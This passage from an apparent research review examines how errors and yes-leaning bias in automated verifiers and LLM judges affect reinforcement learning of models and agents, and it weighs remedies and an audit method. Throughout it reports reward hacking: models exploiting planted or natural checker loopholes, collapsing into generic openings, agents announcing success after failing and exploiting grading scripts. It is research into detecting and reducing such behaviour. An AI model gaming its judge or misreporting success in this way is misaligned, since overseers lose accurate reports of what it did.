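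Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report even milder losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 others. In the main experiment, they flipped every test result for some groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average late in training was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached without noise, though at 20% the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 30% flipped, the average was 2 points below the noise-free one. Flipping 40% of groups lowered a run's best score by 8 points, and flipping 50% lowered it by 30.

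The experiment is less reassuring than the title, because flipping a whole group does unusually little harm. It exactly reverses every advantage in the group, so as long as fewer than half the groups are flipped, the correct ones outweigh the reversed ones and the average still points in the right direction. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped 10% of individual attempts, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they flipped 10% of groups and 90.0% without noise. The 86.4% figure comes from only two runs. A bias towards "yes" would probably be more like flipping individual attempts, since it changes the verdict on close calls and leaves the clear cases in the same group unchanged.

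Other results in mathematics are less uniform. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, by Lv, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

Some of the apparent robustness may be specific to Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen had seen the test during its original training. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for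 a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

Experiments by Cai and colleagues show that random-looking noise in rewards can harm a model's performance outside the task it is trained on. They trained small models on mathematics problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, one of these models, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 43.9 on a test of science questions after training on noisy rewards, down from 73.9.

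Cai and colleagues tried to undo the noise by inverting the formula for the average reward. If a developer knows $a$ and $b$, the corrected reward is

$$\hat R = \frac{R - a}{1-a-b},$$

which averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures. GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread removes any constant shift and scaling. The researchers therefore applied it after that step. They also devised a version that needs only $b$, and when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the errors of real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

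### Failures that look finished

All of this assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any failure, but real judges accept some kinds, such as short failures on desktop tasks, much more readily than others.

Split the failures into those that look finished and those that are plain to see. Let $u$ be the share of all attempts that are finished-looking failures, and let the judge accept these at rate $a_1$ and plain failures at rate $a_0$. The average reward becomes

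$$E[R] = a_0 + (1-a_0-b)\,p + (a_1-a_0)\,u,$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta E[R] = (1-a_0-b)\,\nabla_\theta p + (a_1-a_0)\,\nabla_\theta u.$$

The second term rewards the agent for turning plain failures into finished-looking ones. Suppose 40% of the failures look finished, and under the success question the yes-leaning judge accepts 85% of those and 10% of the rest. It still accepts 40% of failures overall, but the gradient is now $0.85\,\nabla_\theta p + 0.75\,\nabla_\theta u$, so turning a plain failure into a finished-looking one raises the expected reward almost as much as turning it into a success. Putting the first jacket from the search results into the basket and announcing that the task is done is also much easier than finding the right jacket.

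At the start, $J$ is still 0.55 and does not show this. But as plain failures disappear, the judge's overall rate of accepting failures climbs towards 85%, and $J$ falls towards 0.10. Measuring a judge only once, before training, can therefore be misleading.

The two wordings may also no longer be equivalent. If the same judge, under the failure question, accepted 11% of finished-looking failures and 1% of plain ones, it would still accept 5% of failures overall, but its gradient would be $0.59\,\nabla_\theta p + 0.10\,\nabla_\theta u$. The pull towards finished-looking failures would be far weaker relative to the pull towards success. These rates are invented, and a real judge might accept finished-looking failures just as often under either question.

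False negatives can shape behaviour in the same way. If a judge rejects successes that the agent doesn't clearly announce, training rewards the agent for announcing them more prominently. This is harmless in itself, but the agent might also start announcing success when it has failed.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies such systematic errors, which depend on a property of the response and which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. According to Gupta and Joshi, the experiments used arithmetic tasks with errors planted in the checker. A model trained with a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" solved 0.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When the checker rewarded responses for opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third trigger worked only half the time, and the model didn't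 exploit it.

Two quantities predicted the damage. One was how often the model produced the trigger before training, which explains why a model can go a whole run without learning to exploit a rare loophole. The other was how much more reward a response earned with the trigger than without it, which suggests that a weak agent may be easier to corrupt than a strong one. A trigger that works half the time wouldn't help a model that can solve most of the problems, but it would greatly increase the reward of an agent that succeeds on 5% of its tasks.

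Models also learn to exploit judging errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model against a judge that tended to accept answers with a generic opening; 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". When another judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 updates.

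Not every systematic error has this effect. In one set of programming problems, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs. The model's reward in training rose by 8.4 points while its accuracy on new problems hardly changed, but the wrong programs didn't become more common over 800 updates. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. An occasional false positive on an unreadable screenshot may therefore be harmless, but any language model can write a confident closing message that leads to one.

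### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

The choice between a lenient wording and a strict one depends partly on which error does more harm, and the experimental results on this conflict.

At $J = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues' model did better when the checker rejected 70% of successes (16.0%) than when it accepted 70% of failures (14.6%). The researchers say this supports their prediction about late training, but their formula predicts the opposite. Under the formula, the remaining error eventually shrinks faster when there are no false negatives, which favours the checker that accepted failures.

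The spread of rewards is a better explanation. At the starting success rate of 12.8%, the large-group formula gives a gap of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the difference shrinks to about a quarter but still has the right sign. If this explanation is correct, the ranking should reverse for a model that already solves most of its problems, with false negatives doing more harm. Rad and colleagues tested only one weak model, so the reversal remains a prediction.

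Older evidence from simulated worlds also suggests that false positives harm training. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three games, adding to each game's own rewards a reward for behaviour that a vision-language model scored as matching a written instruction. On average, agents trained with two versions of this method were 49% and 41% behind an agent rewarded for exploring unfamiliar states. An agent that had only the game's rewards was 28% behind, so the extra rewards did more harm than good. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

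The same matching models also gave high scores to instructions prefixed with "do not", much like the language models that overlook a "not" in a question. Such a reward could reinforce behavior the agent had been told to avoid.

To compare the two errors directly, Huang, Liu and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with correct rewards and planted errors in them. One version removed the reward from a percentage of the goals. The other kept every goal's reward and added small false rewards of 0.1 over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more harm, but the map has far more places than goals, so that version also contained far more errors. The researchers add that their games have very few rewards, which may exaggerate the damage from false ones.

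The evidence that false negatives are a problem comes from mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct, often because the checker couldn't handle a difference in language, format or notation. This percentage is a share of the rejected answers, so it differs from $b$, the share of correct answers that are rejected.

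Such mistakes hurt training when they reject every correct attempt in a group. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems, with eight attempts at each. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, but a more careful check by two language models put the figure at 35%. On the other 15%, the model had solved the problem but learned nothing from it. Gupta and Joshi report that using a small language model to recover wrongly rejected answers raised the average test score from 51.8 to 54.5. The result shows that removing false negatives helps, but it doesn't compare their effect with that of an equal number of false positives.

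Plesner and colleagues tried to make that comparison by giving the two errors different rates, but showed that their design couldn't do it. Each error applied to a whole group at once. If the checker wrongly rejects every success in a group, all the rewards are 0, and if it wrongly accepts every failure, all the rewards are 1. In both cases the rewards are identical, so they give GRPO no learning signal. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the learning signal the same, apart from a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

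They also used two language models as judges of the programs. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model reached 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real unit tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. This suggests that false positives harm training, but Plesner and colleagues say it establishes no general preference for precision, although Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to put precision first. Each judge saw only the programs of the model it was training, there was one run per judge, and the judges may have differed in both the kinds and the number of errors they made.

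Most of these findings are compatible once you account for success rates and loopholes. Random false positives probably do more harm while an agent mostly fails, and false positives that the agent can learn to produce are worse than random errors of either kind. A wording that rejects many successes is still a poor choice if it leaves a struggling agent with no rewards.

### How far do results from mathematics carry over to agents?

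The formula for the average reward depends only on outcomes and verdicts, so it applies to a web agent as well as to a mathematics answer, but its main assumption is less plausible for agents. When a rule that compares final answers makes an error, it is usually a false negative. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics test and accepted no wrong ones. On the same test, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which is closer to how success detectors behave. We can therefore learn little about a lenient judge from evidence about rule-based checkers, though that evidence may be a fair guide to a judge whose wording makes it too strict.

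The judge's errors on agents also vary with visible features of the attempt, such as its length and whether the agent claims to have finished. If judges of desktop tasks kept accepting long and short failures at the rates Andrade and colleagues found, an agent that turned its long failures into short ones would raise the average reward for those attempts from 0.11 to 0.59. It is uncertain whether the agent could do this simply by stopping early. The short failures may have convinced the judge because the agents had nearly completed the task, in which case stopping early on a hard task wouldn't fool it.

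The error rates also change as agents improve. The web judge missed more of a stronger agent's failures, and Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for a verifier that checked text answers without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. Both results come from comparing different models, not from following a single model through training.

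Besides writing a persuasive answer, an agent can change the website or files that the judge inspects. Gupta and Joshi note that in an audit of 13 leading models on tasks with tools, between 0% and 22.3% of attempts exploited flaws in the scripts that graded them. These scripts check the state of the system, so the risk isn't confined to language model judges.

If the judge wrongly accepts a 30-step attempt, training reinforces all 30 decisions. Mathematics answers have the same problem to a degree, but they don't depend on web pages that change between attempts.

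Developers already train agents on model verdicts, as OpenWebRL shows, but Gupta and Joshi say that no studies yet exist of how a verifier's errors affect the result of training agents. Andrade and colleagues' experiments come close, but their judges guided agents through retries and feedback without updating the agents' parameters.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these training experiments changed only the polarity of the judge's question, and Gupta and Joshi's review describes no run that did. Two other experiments reversed the goal. Kwon and colleagues swapped "Yes" and "No" in their training labels, which reversed the behaviour they were rewarding. In Gupta and Joshi's review, negating the criteria in a judge's scoring guide lowered a trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9. A test of polarity would have to keep the goal the same and reverse only the question and the meaning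 of "yes".

Such a test could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks with the same judge. One copy would earn a reward of 1 when the judge answers "yes" to "did the agent succeed?", and the other when it answers "no" to "did the agent fail?" Both prompts would define anything short of full completion as failure. A third copy would learn from scripts that check the true outcome, and the same scripts would measure the progress of all three.

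A training experiment could miss the effect of wording if the agent succeeds on about half its tasks, because the yes-leaning judge then produces almost the same spread of rewards under either question. The web agent in Andrade and colleagues' main test succeeded on 47% of its tasks, so researchers who used those tasks might wrongly conclude that wording is harmless. The desktop tasks, with a success rate of 22%, would be a better choice because the large-group gap there would be about 1.10 under the success question and 1.46 under the failure question.

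Each version would also need several runs. In Plesner and colleagues' four runs without noise, which differed only in random seed, the best scores had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Training on live or simulated websites is likely to vary more. Recording the judge's error rates separately for short, long and finished-looking failures throughout training would show whether one wording only slows the agent's learning or also leads it to produce failures that look more like successes.

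## Which ways of asking and reading the answer reduce the effect?

Combining the answers to the success question and the failure question removes a lean towards "yes" but not leniency. Adjusting the detector's cut-off using labelled attempts can remove both, if the developer can see the model's probabilities. Changing the answer format removes little besides preferences for particular words, letters or positions. Researchers have tried few of these remedies on success detectors, so much of the case for them rests on arithmetic and tests on text.

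### Combining two answers

Suppose a program asks a detector both questions about each attempt. As before, $s$ and $f$ are 1 when the answers to the success and failure questions are "yes". The program could pay the average of the two verdicts,

$$R = \frac{s + (1-f)}{2},$$

which is 1 if both answers mean success, 0 if both mean failure and one half if they contradict each other. A lean that adds the same amount to the chance of "yes" on each question cancels out. Leniency raises $s$ and lowers $f$, so it stays in the average. So does anything else that pushes both verdicts the same way, such as a false reviewer's note in both prompts.

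A stricter rule gives a score of 1 only when the judge answers yes to "succeeded" and no to "failed", and 0 otherwise. Its effect depends on whether the judge's errors on the two questions are independent. The table shows both cases for the yes-leaning judge. In the "one impression" column, the judge forms a single view of each attempt, and the question changes only the threshold for answering yes.

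| Rule | Successes / failures rewarded, independent errors | Successes / failures rewarded, one impression |
|---|---|---|
| Success question alone | 95% / 40% | 95% / 40% |
| Failure question alone | 60% / 5% | 60% / 5% |
| Average of both (mean reward) | 0.775 / 0.225 | 0.775 / 0.225 |
| Both answers must mean success | 57% / 2% | 60% / 5% |

If the errors on the two questions are independent, the strict rule of accepting only attempts that pass both gives a cleaner set of attempts to imitate. At a true success rate of 5%, 60% of the accepted attempts would be real successes, compared with 39% for the failure question alone. If both answers come from one impression, every attempt that passes the failure question also passes the success question, so asking the success question too adds nothing. For a judge that leans towards "no", the success question is the stricter one, and the failure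 question would add nothing.

The two rates differ by 55 points in every row, so stricter combinations don't strengthen the average push towards success in reinforcement learning. They do change the spread of rewards and the purity of a filtered set.

On web tasks, Andrade and colleagues found that a majority vote over repeated replies raised the share of successes accepted only from 90% to 92%. If the errors were independent, even three votes would have raised it to at least 97%, which suggests that errors on the same attempt are strongly correlated. However, the study repeated the same question each time, and adding a reversed question might make the errors less correlated.

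Giving a reward of one half when the judge's answers contradict each other has a drawback when most attempts fail. At a 5% success rate, the yes-leaning judge's average reward is about 0.25, so an attempt with contradictory answers scores above average and training reinforces it. In the one-impression case, 95% of those attempts are failures. The program could instead leave them out of the update. It would then reward 92% of the remaining successes and 8% of the remaining failures, but the agent would learn nothing from 35% of its attempts, including most of the borderline ones.

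Asking both questions doubles the number of calls, which would raise the cost of the OpenWebRL training run from about $545 to $1,090. It also adds any errors the detector makes because the failure question is harder.

### Correcting the probabilities of "yes" and "no"

Some detectors answer with a single word, and the developer can read the probability the model assigned to each possible word. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) introduced a method that uses these probabilities to correct a bias without changing the question. In *RBCorr* (2026), they tested the method on 12 open-weight models and reduced the number of labelled questions it needs.

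The method starts with a calibration set, a small group of labelled questions of which half have the correct answer "yes". For each question, a program reads the logarithm of the probability of "yes" and of "no", adding together the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" with and without a space before it. It then averages each logarithm over the set. If the model has no bias, the two averages should be about equal. For a new question $x$, the program subtracts the averages and picks the larger result, so it answers "yes" when

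$$\ell_{\text{yes}}(x) - \bar\ell_{\text{yes}} > \ell_{\text{no}}(x) - \bar\ell_{\text{no}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm for the new question and $\bar\ell$ is the average from the calibration set.

An example on Bhatt and Ivanova's conference poster says that Sally pays Harry a salary and asks whether Sally is Harry's boss. The model's log probabilities are −4.675 for "yes" and −5.179 for "no", so it correctly answers "yes" by a margin of about 0.5. Subtracting an average "yes" lead of 0.3, measured on a calibration set, would leave that answer unchanged, but subtracting an average lead of 0.8 would change it to "no". The correction can therefore make a correct answer wrong even when it improves accuracy overall.

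Anyone implementing the correction from the 2025 paper should check its sign. The paper describes adding the correction for "yes" and subtracting it for "no", which would strengthen the bias if the scores are defined as in the paper's formula. The poster and the 2026 paper subtract the averages, which fits the goal of reducing the bias.

In the 2025 study, the correction removed between 91% and 106% of the average bias (above 100% means it slightly overcorrected) and raised average accuracy by 1% to 7% of its starting value. That version used 80% of the questions for calibration. In the 2026 tests, 100 labelled questions were generally enough, and larger sets added little. The table gives the results for one pair of models on four sets of yes-or-no questions.

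| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy before → after | Instruction-trained version, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| Situations in context | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

The correction brought the share of "yes" answers to within 2 percentage points of 50% in all eight cases. Accuracy improved much less for the instruction-trained model, which was less biased to begin with. Success detectors usually use instruction-trained models.

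### What would this do for a success detector?

Because the method uses correct answers, it doesn't depend on why the detector answers "yes" too often, and it moves the threshold in the same way for a lean towards "yes" and for leniency. Both invented judges accept 95% of successes and 40% of failures under the success question. If the scores rise in step with the evidence, the correction would move their thresholds to the midpoint, where they would accept 83% of successes and 17% of failures. That would widen the difference between the two rates from 55 to 66 points, which none of the combination rules for the yes-leaning judge could do.

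A single correction, however, can't make the detector better at telling successes from failures. It also treats all attempts alike, so a detector that accepts failures more often when they look finished will still do so after the correction.

The calibration set must contain equal numbers of successes and failures, even if most of the agent's attempts fail. Finding 50 successes at a 5% success rate requires labelling about 1,000 attempts. A related method, batch calibration, avoids labels by averaging over the incoming questions, and it did nearly as well on Bhatt and Ivanova's balanced yes-or-no questions. If the agent mostly fails, though, batch calibration would treat the detector's many correct "no" answers as bias. At a 5% success rate, it would place the invented judges' threshold near the typical failure, and they would accept 46% of failures instead of 40%.

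A correction made for one set-up also often fails in another. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one model, dataset or prompt format to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only 22% of transfers between datasets met that standard, and only 10% of transfers between models or between prompts did. A developer who switches from the success question to the failure question will therefore probably need to calibrate again.

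The method needs the probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also works best with short answers. When a detector reasons at length, the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the detector writes it, so the probabilities of the final word may be too extreme to correct. RoboJev, the robot detector, fits the method well because its formula already includes a fixed correction for each word.

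Nobody appears to have published a test of this exact correction on a detector's yes-or-no answers about agents, but Andrade and colleagues tried two related methods. They asked a judge to rate its confidence that the agent's work was correct and used 605 labelled attempts to convert the ratings into calibrated probabilities. The share of failures caught rose only from 37% to 40%. About 74% of the ratings fell in the top tenth of the scale, and no conversion can separate attempts that have the same rating.

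Their other attempt calibrated the share of "success" verdicts among eight replies. It worked better, but they report that a plain cut-off of 0.5 could eliminate the gain.

### Neutral options in rotating order

The developer can avoid "yes" and "no" by naming both outcomes: "Which statement is correct? A: The agent completed the task in full. B: The agent did not complete the task in full." This question doesn't assert either outcome, so a detector's tendency to agree with the question doesn't favour either answer. The question should also avoid words that appear in only one option, since models tend to choose the statement that repeats a word from the question.

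The order of the options has to rotate, which it did not in Braun's neutral questions, and so does the letter assigned to each outcome. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) randomly assigns "true" and "false" to the letters A and B for each item, then reads the probability of the letter that means "true". To measure the bias, the researchers keep the statement fixed, swap the letters and record how much the probability of the same answer changes.

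Assigning the answer letters at random prevents a bias toward A from favouring "success" across the whole dataset, but each verdict still depends on which letter stands for "success". This matters in GRPO, which compares the rewards of a group of attempts at the same task. If A means "success" for one attempt and "failure" for another, a bias toward A can give two equally good attempts different rewards. The developer can avoid this by using the same letters and order throughout each group and changing them between groups. Averaging over both letter assignments and both orders would balance letter and order effects within every verdict, but it would require four calls per attempt.

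Changing only the answer letters isn't enough if they still stand for "true" and "false", because the model still has a claim to affirm. Huang's letter experiments showed that some models affirm too often. Neutral options don't remove leniency either, as Andrade and colleagues found with numbered options.

### Letting the judge write freely

The judge could also describe the outcome in its own words, for example "the agent put the right jacket in the basket but never paid". A second model would then read that description and record whether it describes a fully completed task. The judge doesn't choose from a list of options, so it can't favour one for its wording or position.

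Huang tested this with moral dilemmas and found that the second model's task was easy. Two model families transcribed the same 23,035 replies and agreed on 99.3% of those that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one recorded a decision and the other recorded none. Swapping the order of the transcriber's labels, replacing them with neutral ones or repeating the request never reversed a decision.

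A clearly stated verdict on an agent should be easy to transcribe. But suppose an agent asked to buy a jacket leaves it in the basket. If the judge's description mentions the basket and omits the payment, the transcriber has to decide what counts as success, which is a new judgment. The prompt should therefore ask the judge to state whether every requirement was met. The program also needs a rule for replies without a clear verdict, which Huang recommends keeping as a separate outcome.

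Asking for a free-text answer does not make a lenient judge stricter or ensure that the judge describes the attempt accurately. GPT-5's contradictory rationales about the video game show that a model can write a sensible case for either verdict. Free text also requires an extra call per attempt to transcribe the answer, although a small, cheap model can probably do this.

### Asking the model to consider the reverse

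A program can also show the model both wordings and let it revise its answer, instead of combining two separate answers. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) developed this method in *DeFrame* to make models treat demographic groups more fairly. The model first answers the question as given, then rewrites the question in the opposite framing. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently, then revises its first answer using the guideline. This takes four calls to the model.

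On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the method reduced the average difference in bias between positive and negative framings by 92%. With Llama 3.1 8B, using the reversed question as well as the guideline and the revision cut the remaining difference from 3.4 to 0.2 points on questions about disability, but only from 2.8 to 2.5 on gender and hardly at all on race.

Lim and colleagues also tested the method on 18,900 yes-or-no decisions about people, half of them reworded so that "no" was the favourable answer, and report that it improved consistency. But their measure can't detect an overall bias towards "yes", which is what matters for success detectors. It compares the log-odds of a favourable decision for one group with those for another, so a bias that shifts both equally cancels out, and a model could score perfectly while still saying "yes" far too often.

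For a success detector, the guideline would have to define task completion instead of fairness. The model would also see the agent's attempt while writing the guideline, which Andrade and colleagues' two-step method avoids. Their method is the better choice for reducing leniency because they tested it on agents and it takes only two calls.

### A worked audit

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know whether the detector is biased toward yes or no. Suppose the agent from the jacket example must now complete the purchase and succeeds in 22% of its attempts. The audit to identify the detector's bias has six steps.

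| Step | In this example | Tested on detectors for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the success criterion | Both prompts count anything short of a confirmed order as a failure, including an outcome missing from the record | In part: Andrade and colleagues varied the criteria, but report no prompt of this kind |
| Sample labelled attempts | 100 successes and 100 failures, drawn at random from the current agent's work | Yes |
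| Ask both questions in both answer orders | Four prompts per attempt | In part: Andrade and colleagues reversed the order of criteria, but nobody appears to have reversed the question |
| Repeat identical prompts | Each prompt twice, mixed in with the others | Yes, though not alongside a reversed question |
| Report errors by outcome | Separate rates for successes and failures | Yes |
| Choose the wording by the use of the reward | See below | No |

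Finding 100 successes takes about 450 labelled attempts. The 1,600 calls to the detector would cost about $20 at OpenWebRL's prices, so most of the expense is labelling. With 100 failures, the developer can estimate an error rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. Hand-picked borderline attempts can help expose a bias toward yes or no, but they should go into a separate set because they would inflate the error rates measured on ordinary attempts.

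Repeat judgments should cover every attempt, because instability can be concentrated in a few. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of responses to 29 tasks. Their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on identical prompts. Many tasks produced no flips, but eight per judge had flip rates above 20%.

The audit should also use the same software as the training run. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that running a judge inside an agent program, instead of calling it directly, reduced the measured effect of wording. The judge's answers to identical prompts were also much less consistent, so the smaller effect didn't come from a steadier judge.

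Suppose that reversing the answer order changes no more verdicts than repeating the prompt does. The developer can then pool the verdicts from both orders.

| | Success question | Failure question | Both must mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 96% | 85% | 84% |
| Failures accepted | 50% | 22% | 20% |
| Real successes among accepted attempts | 35% | 52% | 54% |
| Large-group GRPO gap | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

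On the threshold scale, this detector's lean towards "yes" is about 0.37 and its leniency is about 0.50. It distinguishes successes from failures almost equally well under both questions (1.75 and 1.81), so the failure question isn't harder for it.

The strict rule accepts 20% of failures, close to the 22% accepted with the failure question alone. It would accept only 11% if the errors under the two wordings were independent, so the detector makes mostly the same mistakes under both. Asking both questions in training would double the compute for very little benefit.

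The failure question is better for selecting which attempts to imitate, because 52% of the attempts accepted under it are real successes, compared with 35% under the other wording. It is also better for GRPO at this success rate. If the error rates stayed fixed, it would keep the larger gap until the agent succeeded about 85% of the time. Both wordings still need a correction for leniency, since nearly half of the attempts accepted even under the failure question are failures. The developer could add the two-step method or, if the probabilities are available, correct the cut-off.

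The verdicts are a poor measure of how often the agent succeeds. The true success rate is 22%, but the verdicts put it at 60% with the success question and 36% with the failure question. In principle, the developer could correct these rates by subtracting the share of failures accepted and dividing by Youden's index. But for the success question, the uncertainty in that share, estimated at 50%, would alone leave the corrected rate anywhere between about 0% and 36%. The 450 labels collected for the audit give the success rate directly, to within about 4 points.

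A strict wording is fairly safe if the verdict only triggers another try. In Andrade and colleagues' web experiment, the agent usually kept its correct result after a wrong rejection, so false negatives matter less in this case. In training, the developer should repeat the audit on the agent's latest attempts as it improves, because its failures may become harder to detect.
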